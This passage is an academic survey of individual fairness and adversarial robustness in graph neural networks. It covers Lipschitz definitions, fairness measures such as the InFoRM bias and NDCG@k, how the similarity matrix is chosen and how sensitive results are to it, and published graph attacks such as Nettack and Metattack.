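Individual fairness and adversarial robustness have the same mathematical form, but neither guarantees the other. For fairness, one compares two nodes in the same graph. For robustness, one compares the same node in two versions of the graph. Let $f(G,u)$ be the class probabilities that a GNN gives node $u$ in a graph $G$ with its features, and let $G'$ be an altered copy of $G$. As Lipschitz conditions, the two requirements are

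$$\text{fairness:}\quad D\big(f(G,u), f(G,v)\big) \le d(u,v) \quad \text{for all nodes } u, v$$

$$\text{robustness:}\quad D\big(f(G,u), f(G',u)\big) \le K\,\rho(G,G') \quad \text{for all altered copies } G'$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, $d$ is the fairness metric and $\rho$ is the size of the perturbation. The second condition keeps a prediction unchanged only if the node's margin is wide enough. *fAux* (2022), a paper on testing models for unfairness, compares similar formulas for ordinary networks and calls them nearly identical. But robustness tests look for weaknesses to abnormal inputs, while fairness tests look for an influence of protected attributes.

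### Where the two conditions differ

An attacker's budget is a guess at how much an attacker could change unnoticed, whereas $d$ is a judgement about which differences between applicants should count. The two conditions also cover different inputs. Dwork and colleagues apply the fairness condition to the people who exist, not to every possible combination of features. A bank's model could therefore satisfy it for every client and still behave erratically on data no client has submitted, which is the kind of data an attacker creates.

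Fairness is stricter than robustness in another respect. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, point out that the fairness condition applies uniformly to all inputs, while a certified radius depends on the input. A model can be robust for most nodes and fragile for a few, but it violates fairness if even one pair of nodes receives predictions that differ too much for how similar the nodes are.

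This strict condition works for probabilities but hardly for yes-or-no decisions. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if features vary continuously over a connected range, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy it give everyone the same decision. Any other rule has a boundary, and two almost identical people on opposite sides of it can get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by making the decision random. If Ana's probability of approval is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49, the bank approves each of them with that probability. If it instead approves everyone above 0.5, Ana gets the loan and Ben doesn't. Räz (2023) warns more generally in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a threshold can turn fair scores into unfair decisions.

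### From similar people to sensitive directions

Dwork and colleagues had already connected their fairness condition to the stability of an output when its input changes. Suppose the condition applies to databases instead of people, and $d$ is $\epsilon$ times the number of records in which two databases differ. With the second of their two choices for $D$, which compares ratios of probabilities, the condition becomes differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of a program's answers. The comparison is then between a database and an altered copy, as in robustness.

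*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced SenSR, a training method based on the connection, which imitates a correspondence study. In a well-known example, described in *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020), researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs and randomly assigned them white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. Changing the name on a CV is a perturbation, and SenSR searches for such perturbations automatically.

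The search needs a distance that ignores sensitive differences:

$$d(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top\,\Sigma\,(x-x')$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ removes the sensitive directions, such as those along which names differ from one another, so movement along them costs nothing. For each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, SenSR then looks for

$$x_i^* = \arg\max_x \;\ell(h(x), y_i) - \lambda\, d(x, x_i)^2$$

where $h$ is the model, $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ is the price of moving. The method adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the average squared distance near a budget, and updates the model on $x_i^*$ instead of $x_i$. Ordinary adversarial training follows the same steps with a standard norm as the distance.

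In an experiment on names, the effect of robust training depended heavily on the distance used. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to rate words as positive or negative. The network was 95 per cent accurate, but it rated names typical of white Americans far more positively than names typical of African Americans, with a gap of 7.0 between the average scores. Robust training with Euclidean distance reduced the gap to 3.9. SenSR reduced it to 0.3, and accuracy fell by only one point. When the task was predicting incomes, SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by more, from 83 to 79 per cent, while the share of people who got the same prediction whether they were listed as a husband or a wife rose from 85 to 93 per cent.

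SenSR does not enforce Dwork and colleagues' condition. It compares each output with the true label rather than with other outputs, and it limits only the average loss, so the condition can still fail for a particular pair of people. Yurochkin and Sun returned to comparing outputs, using a penalty whose weight the user can set separately from accuracy. NIFTY, the GNN training method from the first section, treats a flipped sensitive attribute as another perturbation.

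In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Fleisher (2021) sees a drawback in this kind of invariance, because a model that must ignore a sensitive attribute cannot use it to correct a disadvantage. Dwork and colleagues' metric may use the attribute in this way. For example, a university could regard a white applicant with a score of 1400 on an admissions test and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar, because Black applicants typically have less access to test preparation.

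### When one bound covers both

A single inequality can cover both comparisons if it applies to every node in every graph:

$$D\big(f(G,u), f(G',v)\big) \le K\,\rho\big((G,u),(G',v)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ measures the distance between two nodes together with their surroundings, like the tree distances in the previous section. Setting $G' = G$ compares two people, and setting $v = u$ compares one person before and after a change. The inequality implies fairness if $K\rho$ is never larger than $d$, and it implies robustness for every node whose margin exceeds the change in output that the bound allows.

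The requirement that $K\rho$ not exceed $d$ is hard to meet. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben were 0.6 apart in tree distance, and a summing layer with $K = 1$ gave them outputs 0.2 apart. If they are only 0.05 apart under the bank's metric, the layer satisfies the Lipschitz bound but is still unfair, because 0.2 exceeds 0.05. Lowering $K$ to 1/12 would fix this by reducing the bound to 0.05. But if the bank considers the two equivalent, $d$ is 0 and no positive $K$ is small enough, so $\rho$ must also be 0 whenever $d$ is 0.

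*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a distance for tabular data. It uses a causal model to infer the background factors behind each person's features, then compares people by those factors, ignoring the sensitive attribute. Ana is therefore at distance zero from the man she would have been had her gender been different. A model that is Lipschitz in this distance must give both the same outcome, which is counterfactual fairness, and small changes in the background factors can change its outputs only slightly. The paper proves that its condition implies both counterfactual fairness and robustness, but that neither of these implies the condition.

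They also trained models with a penalty based on this distance. On the Adult income dataset, switching the sensitive attribute or slightly changing other features altered the prediction for 21 per cent of people after ordinary training, 22 per cent after standard adversarial training and 7 per cent after training with the penalty. When the sensitive attribute stayed fixed, the figure was 4 or 5 per cent for all three, so the gain was almost entirely in fairness. The result for standard adversarial training is weak evidence that robustness leaves unfairness unchanged, because that training did not make the model more robust either.

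Individual fairness constrains a model only once the metric is fixed. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that every model is fair under some metric. If the distance between two people is defined as the difference between their outcomes, the condition always holds. For example, a bank that approves men and refuses women satisfies the condition under a metric that places men and women far apart.

### Fair but not robust, robust but not fair

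Suppose Fay and Gus have the same features, and each has co-signed one loan, with Hana. A GCN gives them identical representations because every sum it computes for Fay has the same terms as the corresponding sum for Gus. If the bank's similarity matrix marks only these two as similar, the model is perfectly individually fair.

Suppose Fay's and Gus's rescaled credit scores are 0.1 and Hana's is 0, and a one-layer GCN with a weight of 1 approves everyone whose output is above zero. Fay and Gus each get $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(0) = 0.05$, so the bank approves both. If Hana's score drops to −0.2, each gets about −0.03, and the bank refuses both. The model still treats Fay and Gus equally, but a change of 0.2 in Hana's score has flipped both of their predictions.

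A model can also be adversarially robust without being individually fair. The bank that approves men and refuses women is an example, with gender recorded as 1 or 0 and the threshold at 0.5. Changing the features by a Euclidean distance of less than 0.5 does not alter any decision, and neither does changing the edges. But a man and a woman with the same finances are a distance of 1 apart, so a robustness guarantee with a radius of 0.5 does not cover this pair. A larger radius would cover them only if it were at least 1.

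Similar people can also differ by many edges. If the bank considers only finances relevant, two clients with equal finances are similar even if their neighbourhoods differ by twenty edges. A certificate that covers five edge flips for one client therefore does not cover the other.

A constant predictor trivially satisfies the fairness condition, and no perturbation can change its output. It fails to be robust only if robustness also requires the prediction to be correct.

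### Robust individual fairness

Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, add correctness to the definition. They call two people similar if they differ only in sensitive attributes. Let $\tilde{v}$ be a perturbed version of a person whose true label is $y$, and let $I(\tilde{v})$ contain $\tilde{v}$ and everyone similar to it. A model has robust individual fairness for this person if, for every allowed perturbation,

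$$D(y, f(v')) \le K\,d(\tilde{v}, v') \quad \text{for all } v' \in I(\tilde{v})$$

The definition is equivalent to requiring both robustness and fairness. The set includes $\tilde{v}$ itself, at distance zero, so the prediction for $\tilde{v}$ must equal $y$, which is robustness. By the triangle inequality, $D(f(\tilde{v}), f(v'))$ is at most $D(f(\tilde{v}), y) + D(y, f(v'))$. The first term is zero and the second is at most $K\,d(\tilde{v}, v')$, which gives fairness. Conversely, if fairness holds and every perturbed version gets the correct label, replacing $f(\tilde{v})$ by $y$ in the fairness condition gives the formula above.

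Li and colleagues tested seven architectures on four datasets about income, bank marketing, recidivism and employment. None of the models was a GNN. Their attack, RIFair, changes the same non-sensitive features of a person and a similar counterpart, and tries to cause three kinds of failure. Averaged over the models, it succeeded this often:

| Failure | Prediction for the person | Prediction for the counterpart | Share of people |
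|---|---|---|---|
| True biased | correct | different | 72% |
| False biased | wrong | different | 19% |
| False fair | wrong | the same | 16% |

The shares overlap because different perturbations can make the same person's case fail in different ways. For 27 per cent of people, all three attempts failed. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. The Wide&Deep model had the second-lowest rate of wrong predictions under attack, 31 per cent, but the highest rate of unfair ones, 99 per cent. Choosing a model for its robustness alone could therefore mean choosing the least fair one.

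According to Li and colleagues, most of the unfair results occur because the same perturbation moves two similar people's scores in the same direction but by different amounts, so one crosses the decision threshold first. In one example, the model gave two 16-year-olds who differed only in race probabilities of 0.88 and 0.89 for the correct answer. After the attack, these fell to 0.58 and 0.48, so only the first prediction was still correct. However, the perturbation was hardly realistic, since it changed "Grade 10" to "Grade degree" and replaced the age with a placeholder for an unknown word.

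They also conclude that perturbations damage fairness more easily than accuracy, with average success rates of 73 per cent for fairness and 32 per cent for accuracy. That ranking depends on the attack. It reversed when they used two older attacks, one designed to cause errors and the other to cause unfairness, which averaged about 72 per cent for accuracy and 25 per cent for fairness. In a GNN, the outputs for similar people can also change at different rates because those people have different numbers of neighbours.

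### Is treating similar people alike enough?

Fleisher argues that a decision can satisfy individual fairness and still be unfair. In one of his examples, a college's system recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, a system gives fair scores for the risk of reoffending until its makers raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Both systems treat similar people similarly, yet each person could reasonably complain of unfairness. If Fleisher is right, treating similar people alike is at most a necessary condition for fairness.

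One could reply that such decisions are unjust or harmful rather than unfair. Fleisher answers that on John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, and that many accounts of fairness require a justification each person could accept. He adds that even if the reply were right, individual fairness would permit plainly wrong decisions, and so would matter less for making machine learning ethical.

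Ben-David and colleagues do not address Fleisher's cases, but their view that unfairness always involves a comparison gives the reply a principled basis. A rejected applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere has shown that the university made a mistake. To show that the rejection was unfair, the applicant would have to point to someone who got in with lower grades, and there is no such person when the university rejects everyone.

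Räz doubts that universal rejection is discrimination, since nobody is worse off because of their group, but he finds other cases in which somebody is. Suppose a fair model scores job applicants from 0 to 1. The employer reverses the order of scores between 0.5 and 0.6, adds 0.1 to all lower scores and subtracts 0.1 from all higher ones. No two scores move further apart, so the model still satisfies individual fairness, and any Lipschitz bound on its sensitivity to perturbations still holds. But an applicant who had 0.6 now has 0.5 and ranks below one who had 0.5. If most applicants near 0.6 belong to one minority and most near 0.5 do not, the change harms that minority, and the comparative view cannot be used to defend it. Group statistics can reveal the harm, which supports Fleisher's advice to use individual fairness alongside group measures. Binns (2019) likewise argues in *On the Apparent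 Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two do not fundamentally conflict.

Another response is to strengthen the condition. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Benjamin Eva (2024) considers an inverse requirement, $D \ge d$, under which dissimilar people must receive dissimilar scores. Universal rejection violates this requirement. Together the two requirements force $D = d$, which is often impossible. For example, if three clients are all 0.5 apart, their scores must be too, but three numbers cannot all be 0.5 apart. The inverse requirement also works against robustness. Over all possible inputs, it would force the score to move at least as far as the fairness metric does, so even small changes in relevant features would have to change the score.

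## How is individual unfairness measured, and who decides which nodes are similar?

Measuring individual unfairness in a graph requires a similarity matrix and a rule that turns differences in outcome into a number. Most papers use one of two rules. The InFoRM bias adds up the differences in outcome between similar nodes, while NDCG@k checks whether the nodes most similar to a given node also get the closest outcomes. Both rules take the matrix as given, so whoever chooses it can change the measured unfairness even if the predictions stay the same.

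### Adding up the differences

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, start from a condition on pairs. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$, and let $y_i$ be the outcome for node $i$, which may be a single score, a list of class probabilities or a representation. For some tolerance $\epsilon$, they require

$$\|y_i - y_j\|^2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

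The more similar two nodes are, the closer their outcomes must be, and a pair with similarity 0 has no limit. Kang and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz condition with $1/S_{ij}$ as the distance. It is looser than Dwork and colleagues' version for identical nodes. If similarities run from 0 to 1, the outcomes of two identical nodes may still differ by up to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whereas Dwork and colleagues' version requires equal outcomes when the metric puts the nodes at distance zero.

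A single pair can break this condition, which Kang and colleagues consider too restrictive. They therefore add it up over all pairs and define the overall bias as

$$\mathrm{Bias}(Y,S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S_{ij}\,\|y_i - y_j\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y), \qquad L_S = D_S - S$$

The matrix $Y$ has one row of outcomes per node, $D_S$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $S$, and $L_S$ is the Laplacian of $S$. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor ½ corrects for the double sum counting every pair twice. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) equates the trace with the double sum without the ½, so two papers can report values that differ by a factor of two for the same predictions.

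Suppose a bank's model gives Ivo a score of 0.9, Jana 0.4 and Kofi 0.8. Ivo's similarity is 1 to Jana and 0.5 to Kofi, and Jana's similarity to Kofi is 0. The bias is

$$1 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0 \times 0.4^2 = 0.255$$

The trace form gives the same number:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1 & -0.5 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = 0.255$$

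Almost all of the bias comes from Ivo and Jana. If the bank sets their similarity at only 0.5, the bias falls to 0.13, although no score changes.

Summing over pairs also lets a pair that meets the pairwise condition offset one that breaks it. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, Ivo and Jana break the condition because their squared difference is 0.25. But the sum over the two pairs with non-zero similarity may reach $2 \times 0.15 = 0.30$, so the model as a whole counts as fair.

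The bias has no natural scale. Salganik and colleagues measured it for a plain GCN and got about 32,600 on a co-author graph and 111 on Citeseer. The value depends on the number of pairs and the size of the representations. Multiplying every representation by ten multiplies the bias by a hundred, even if the predicted classes don't change. An inaccurate model can also have a low bias. In their experiments on Cora, a method called PFR reduced the bias to zero, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.37, compared with 0.86 for the plain GCN.

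### Comparing two rankings

Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks*, call predictions fair if, for each node, ranking the other nodes by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by closeness of outcome. They use rankings instead of absolute differences because inputs and outcomes have different units, which makes it hard to choose a Lipschitz constant. One limit may also suit some nodes and not others. In their example, one node violates the Lipschitz condition when paired with the node whose outcome is closest to its own, while another node satisfies it when paired with one of the nodes whose outcomes are furthest from its own.

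NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure from research on search engines, expresses how far the two rankings agree among the top $k$ places. In its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{NDCG@}k(i) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} S_{i,\pi(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{k} S_{i,\sigma(r)}/\log_2(r+1)}$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the node with the $r$-th closest outcome to node $i$, and $\sigma(r)$ is the $r$-th most similar node according to the matrix. The logarithm gives less weight to lower places. The value is 1 if the order is right, and researchers report the average over all nodes, often multiplied by 100.

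With $k = 2$, Ivo's value is 0.86 because Jana is more similar to him than Kofi is, but Kofi's score is closer to his. Jana's value is 0.63 and Kofi's is 1, so the average of the three is 0.83.

NDCG@k detects a wrong order even when the bias sum is small. Suppose the bank moves the scores closer together, to 0.72 for Ivo, 0.67 for Jana and 0.71 for Kofi. The bias sum falls by a factor of 100, to 0.00255, but NDCG@2 is still 0.83 because Jana's score is still the furthest from Ivo's.

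The ranking measure can also miss a large difference that the sum detects. If Ivo gets 0.45, Jana 0.85 and Kofi 0, every ranking is correct and NDCG@2 is 1, the highest possible score. Yet the bias is 0.261, slightly more than at the start, and a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would accept Jana and refuse Ivo.

Halving every similarity in the matrix halves the bias but doesn't change NDCG@k, which depends only on relative similarities. Halving only the similarity between Ivo and Jana improves both measures, with the average NDCG@2 rising from 0.83 to 0.88.

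Experiments suggest that the two measures can also disagree in practice. In *SaGIF*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified GCN without nonlinearities on ACM, a citation graph. Its NDCG@10 was 57.2 after ordinary training and 34.7 when they added a penalty on the InFoRM bias. The penalty may not fully explain the drop, because PFR, which has a different objective, scored a similar 35.4. Zhu and colleagues trained both methods for 3,000 rounds, so the length of training may have contributed.

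### Who fills in the matrix

Kang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both take as input a similarity matrix supplied by others, such as a panel of experts. For the credit defaulter graph, the experts would have to assess about 450 million pairs of clients. They may find yes-or-no answers easier to give than numerical scores, but the matrix would have just as many entries.

In experiments, researchers usually compute the similarity matrix from the data. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two nodes' feature vectors, which depends on the angle between them. Another is the Jaccard index, the number of neighbours two nodes share divided by the number of nodes that neighbour either of them.

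These formulas judge similarity in ways that few people would defend for loans. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so if the only features are income and debt, a client with an income of €20,000 and debts of €10,000 has a similarity of 1 to a client with ten times as much of both. If the features include gender, a man and a woman with the same finances count as less similar than two men with those finances. Yeom and Fredrikson proved that every model is fair under some metric, so a low bias under a formula that nobody chose with loans in mind doesn't show that the lending is fair.

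Salganik and colleagues address the case where similarities are available for only some pairs of nodes. They enter a 0 for every other pair, so an unassessed pair looks the same as one that experts consider dissimilar. Their method tries to fill in the missing entries. However, they test it using the cosine similarity of features as the true answer, so the experiments don't measure how well it recovers expert judgement.

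### Similar features, different neighbourhoods

*Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information* (Sium, Li and Varshney) criticises earlier work for considering only node features and ignoring a node's position in the graph. This criticism is slightly too broad, since some papers measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which uses graph structure. But Zhu and colleagues note that similarity matrices often rely on either features or structure alone.

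Zhu and colleagues studied how often the choice matters. For each node $v$, they listed the $k$ nodes with the most similar features, $s_v^f$, and the $k$ nodes with the most similar sets of neighbours, $s_v^t$, using cosine similarity for both. They define the node's similarity consistency as the share of names that appear on both lists:

$$c_v = \frac{|s_v^f \cap s_v^t|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$ and three names in common, for example, the consistency is 0.3.

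They computed this for ACM and for two co-author graphs, one of computer scientists and one of physicists. In all three, most nodes had low consistency. The two lists still overlap more than expected by chance, since two random lists of ten from ACM's 16,484 papers would share 0.006 papers on average. The count covers only levels from 0.1 upwards, so it omits nodes whose lists have nothing in common.

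Zhu and colleagues then grouped nodes by consistency and measured NDCG@10 in each group with more than ten nodes. Fairness tended to rise with consistency on all three graphs. This was true for both a GCN and the simplified version without nonlinearities, and whether they measured fairness by features or by structure. The averages over all nodes, with similarity based on features, were:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | NDCG@10, GCN | NDCG@10, simplified GCN |
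|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 16,484 | 71,980 | 33.3 | 57.2 |
| Coauthor-CS | 18,333 | 81,894 | 45.6 | 72.6 |
| Coauthor-Phy | 34,493 | 247,962 | 32.5 | 49.0 |

The simplified network was nearly as accurate as the GCN on each graph, so architecture alone can greatly change the fairness score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer nonlinearities preserves similarities better.

They attribute the link between fairness and consistency between features and structure to message passing, which makes the representations of connected nodes more similar. If two researchers use the same keywords but have no co-authors in common, averaging moves their representations towards those of different people, and their predictions can diverge. When features and structure agree, averaging mostly combines a node's representation with those of similar nodes.

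Zhu and colleagues call the disagreement the source of individual unfairness in GNNs, but a correlation across groups of nodes is not enough to establish that. A node with few neighbours may share a neighbour with fewer than ten others. Arbitrary nodes with similarity 0 then fill the rest of its structural list and lower its consistency. Such nodes also tend to have more sensitive representations, as explained earlier, which could independently make their outcomes less fair. An experiment that changed consistency while keeping the number of neighbours fixed would help separate the two explanations.

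The finding may also apply less to the credit and bail graphs. Their edges come from feature similarity, so the two lists should agree more often.

Zhu and colleagues combine the two kinds of similarity by building a second graph that connects each node to those with the most similar features. They average the normalised adjacency matrices of the two graphs and compare nodes by their rows in the result. Their training method uses this combined matrix, but they evaluate the method with feature similarity alone to allow a comparison with earlier work. It is still an open question whether the combined matrix is closer to what people would consider similar.

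### What happens if the matrix is slightly wrong

He, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sensitivity of Individual Fairness*, examine how errors in the matrix affect models that use it for training. Such a model balances its ordinary loss $\ell$ against the InFoRM bias:

$$Y^* = \arg\min_Y\; \ell(Y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of fairness. One could retrain the model for every possible error in $S$, but that would take too long. Their method Soul-M instead estimates the effect with an influence function, a statistical tool for predicting how a fitted model would respond to a slight change in its objective.

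The derivation is short if each node has a single score. At the optimum $y^*$ the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\ell(y^*) + 2\alpha L_S\,y^* = 0$. If $S$ changes by $\Delta S$, the scores must shift to make the gradient zero again. Keeping only first-order terms gives

$$\Delta y^* \approx -2\alpha\left(\nabla^2\ell + 2\alpha L_S\right)^{-1} L_{\Delta S}\; y^*$$

Here $\nabla^2\ell$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $L_{\Delta S}$ is the Laplacian of the change. An iterative calculation avoids inverting the large matrix, and for common losses the computation required grows linearly with the number of non-zero similarities.

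This example uses only Ivo and Jana, with $\alpha = 1$ and a loss equal to the squared distance from their original scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If their similarity is 1, the fairness term narrows the gap between their scores from 0.5 to 0.17. If the similarity falls to 0.5, the formula gives an estimated gap of 0.22, while solving the problem again gives 0.25. The formula gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size, because halving a similarity is not a very small change.

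He and colleagues compared Soul-M with retraining on five graphs. They used PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walker would visit them, and spectral clustering, which groups nodes using eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. They conclude that the estimates are good because the largest estimated shift was usually within a factor of ten of the true one. The errors for individual scores were much larger. They divide the largest error by the largest true shift, so estimating no change would score exactly 1. For PageRank with cosine similarity, Soul-M scored between 0.996 and 1.001 on all five graphs, about the same as estimating no change. With Jaccard similarity, it scored between 0.73 and 0.87. For spectral clustering, five of the ten results were below 0.34 and the other five were above 0.88.

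Their second method, Soul-A, looks for a new similarity matrix $\tilde{S}$ that makes the outcomes less sensitive to errors:

$$\min_{\tilde{S}}\; \max_{|\Delta S_{ij}| \le \epsilon}\; \left\|\Delta Y^*(\tilde{S}, \Delta S)\right\|_F$$

The algorithm works on three levels. The lowest finds the fair outcomes $Y^*$ for the current matrix. The middle level searches for the error within the budget $\epsilon$ that shifts these outcomes most, according to the Soul-M estimate. The top level adjusts the matrix to reduce that worst shift. Only similarities that were initially non-zero can change.

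For PageRank, Soul-A reduced sensitivity by over 99 per cent on all five graphs, with both cosine and Jaccard similarity. He and colleagues also used NDCG@50, here to measure how useful a ranking is rather than how fair. On a graph of astrophysicists with Jaccard similarity, a perturbed matrix lowered NDCG@50 from 0.88 to 0.66 without Soul-A, and left it at 0.91 with Soul-A.

The gains were much smaller for classification, the task closest to approving loans. Sensitivity fell by 3 to 14 per cent on three tabular datasets, and accuracy barely changed. The results are only indirect evidence for GNNs, because none of the experiments used one and the formula assumes that scores can change independently of one another, which a GNN's scores cannot do.

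Soul-A also affects who decides which nodes are similar, because it replaces the matrix that experts supplied with one that gives more stable outcomes. It limits the difference between the two matrices only by stopping the updates early. The algorithm doesn't use the experts' reasons for their entries, so it can change an entry even when those reasons were good.

An attacker can use the same search for the worst error. He and colleagues altered the similarity matrix on the five graphs and made PageRank's results less useful with both kinds of similarity. On the graph of astrophysicists with Jaccard similarity, NDCG@50 fell from 0.88 to 0.37. In their table, one of the attacks on the edges did more damage than this attack in 15 of 20 comparisons, although they describe this attack as the most effective in most cases.

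The attack on the matrix is harder to notice than attacks on the edges. It lowered the measured bias in every case, by about three quarters on the graph of astrophysicists, so anyone monitoring only the bias would have concluded that the ranking had become fairer. Attacks on the edges often increased the bias enormously.

### Nodes with nobody to compare them with

Researchers often set low similarities to zero, which saves computation and limits comparisons to nodes that are closely alike. He et al., for instance, keep only entries that exceed the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. This can leave a node isolated in the similarity matrix, even if it has many edges in the graph that the GNN uses. An isolated node adds nothing to the InFoRM bias, whatever outcome it gets, and its NDCG@k is zero divided by zero.

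Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, discuss this problem for a score that they compute for each person separately. The score is the difference between a person's prediction $f_i$ and the average prediction in their neighbourhood, weighted by similarity:

$$\left|\,f_i - \frac{\sum_j S_{ij} f_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}\,\right|$$

Each person belongs to their own neighbourhood with a weight of 1. Jana therefore scores $|0.4 - 0.65| = 0.25$, Ivo 0.22 and Kofi 0.03, so Jana's treatment differs most from that of similar people. If the bank sets her similarity to Ivo to 0, her neighbourhood contains only her. Her score becomes 0 and the InFoRM bias falls to 0.005, although the model still gives her 0.4 and Ivo 0.9.

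Zhao and Ng stress that such a zero is not evidence of fairness. A person can also score 0 because neighbours cancel out, as when the person's prediction is 0.5 and two equally similar neighbours have predictions of 0 and 1, but in that case the two differences do add to the InFoRM bias. The score also depends on who else is in the data, so it can change when new applicants arrive even if the person's own prediction doesn't.

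The experiments used tabular data and ordinary neural networks, but the same calculation applies to a GNN. Isolated people made up 1.5 per cent of the Adult income test set and 0.3 per cent of the test set for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. In WHAS, a small dataset on survival after heart attacks, the share was 25 to 27 per cent. People with unusual records are the most likely to be isolated, and they may be the people for whom a fairness check matters most.

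A looser threshold leaves fewer people isolated, without any neighbours, but it compares people who are less alike. When Zhao and Ng widened the neighbourhoods in WHAS from the closest 5 per cent of pairs to the closest 25 per cent, the isolated share of the training data fell from 10 to 3 per cent, and predictions generally became less accurate. They recommend reporting the share of people who have at least one neighbour and calculating violations for those people separately. If 27 per cent of people are isolated, a violation rate of 30 per cent for the whole dataset means 41 per cent among the people who can be assessed.

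## How often do small changes flip predictions in experiments?

In a benchmark published in 2026, changing a single edge flipped a plain GCN's prediction for up to 32 per cent of the nodes attacked in Cora, and changing five edges flipped it for over 60 per cent. These rates depend heavily on which nodes researchers attack and on whether the attack suits the model. Some flips may also be correct responses to a changed graph.

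### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to change the prediction for one chosen node $v$. Within its budget, it looks for the altered graph that maximises

$$\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z_{v,c} - \ln Z_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $Z_{v,c}$ is the probability that the retrained model gives to class $c$, and $c_{\text{old}}$ is the node's original class. A positive value means that the attack has succeeded.

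Retraining a GCN for every possible change would take far too long, so Nettack trains a simpler surrogate once. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, and its class scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$. Nettack computes exactly how each allowed edge or feature change would alter these scores, makes the most damaging change, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Gradients would be a poor substitute for the exact calculation, because when Zügner and colleagues compared the two for edges, the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign.

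The Nettack experiments targeted 40 nodes at a time, all of which the surrogate model had classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 chosen at random. Each node's budget of changes was its number of neighbours plus two. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora, a GCN classified 90 per cent of the targets correctly before the attack and 1 per cent after it, even though the GCN had been retrained on the altered graph. Attacks on an already trained GCN also succeeded against almost every target. Indirect attacks, in which Nettack could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, were weaker and left 67 per cent of the predictions correct.

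Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, acts only before training and tries to lower accuracy on the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure and asks how the loss after training would respond to a change in each entry:

$$\nabla_A\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_T(A)}(A)\big)$$

Here $\theta_T(A)$ stands for the surrogate's weights after $T$ training steps on the graph $A$. Metattack computes this gradient by differentiating through all $T$ steps (100 in the main experiments). It flips the edge with the largest estimated effect, then retrains the surrogate from scratch. The attacker does not know the test labels, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

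With 5 per cent of the edges changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML and from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer. On Citeseer, that made the GCN less accurate than a model that ignores the graph. On Cora-ML, about 400 edge changes caused about 200 additional errors.

Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, which lowered a GCN's accuracy almost entirely by affecting its training. The accuracy of a GCN trained on the clean graph fell only from 85 to 83 per cent when they applied it to the altered graph. A GCN trained on the altered graph reached just 52 per cent, even on the clean graph.

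These results led to what *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* describes as a general belief that adversarial examples easily fool GNNs. They also prompted many defences, of which *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) counted 49 in major conferences and journals.

### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues reran the main attacks under common conditions because earlier papers had used different data splits, untuned models and set-ups that favoured the new method. They ran 453,461 experiments, counting each training run as one. They used 354,501 of these to choose settings such as the number of layers, and the rest for attacks.

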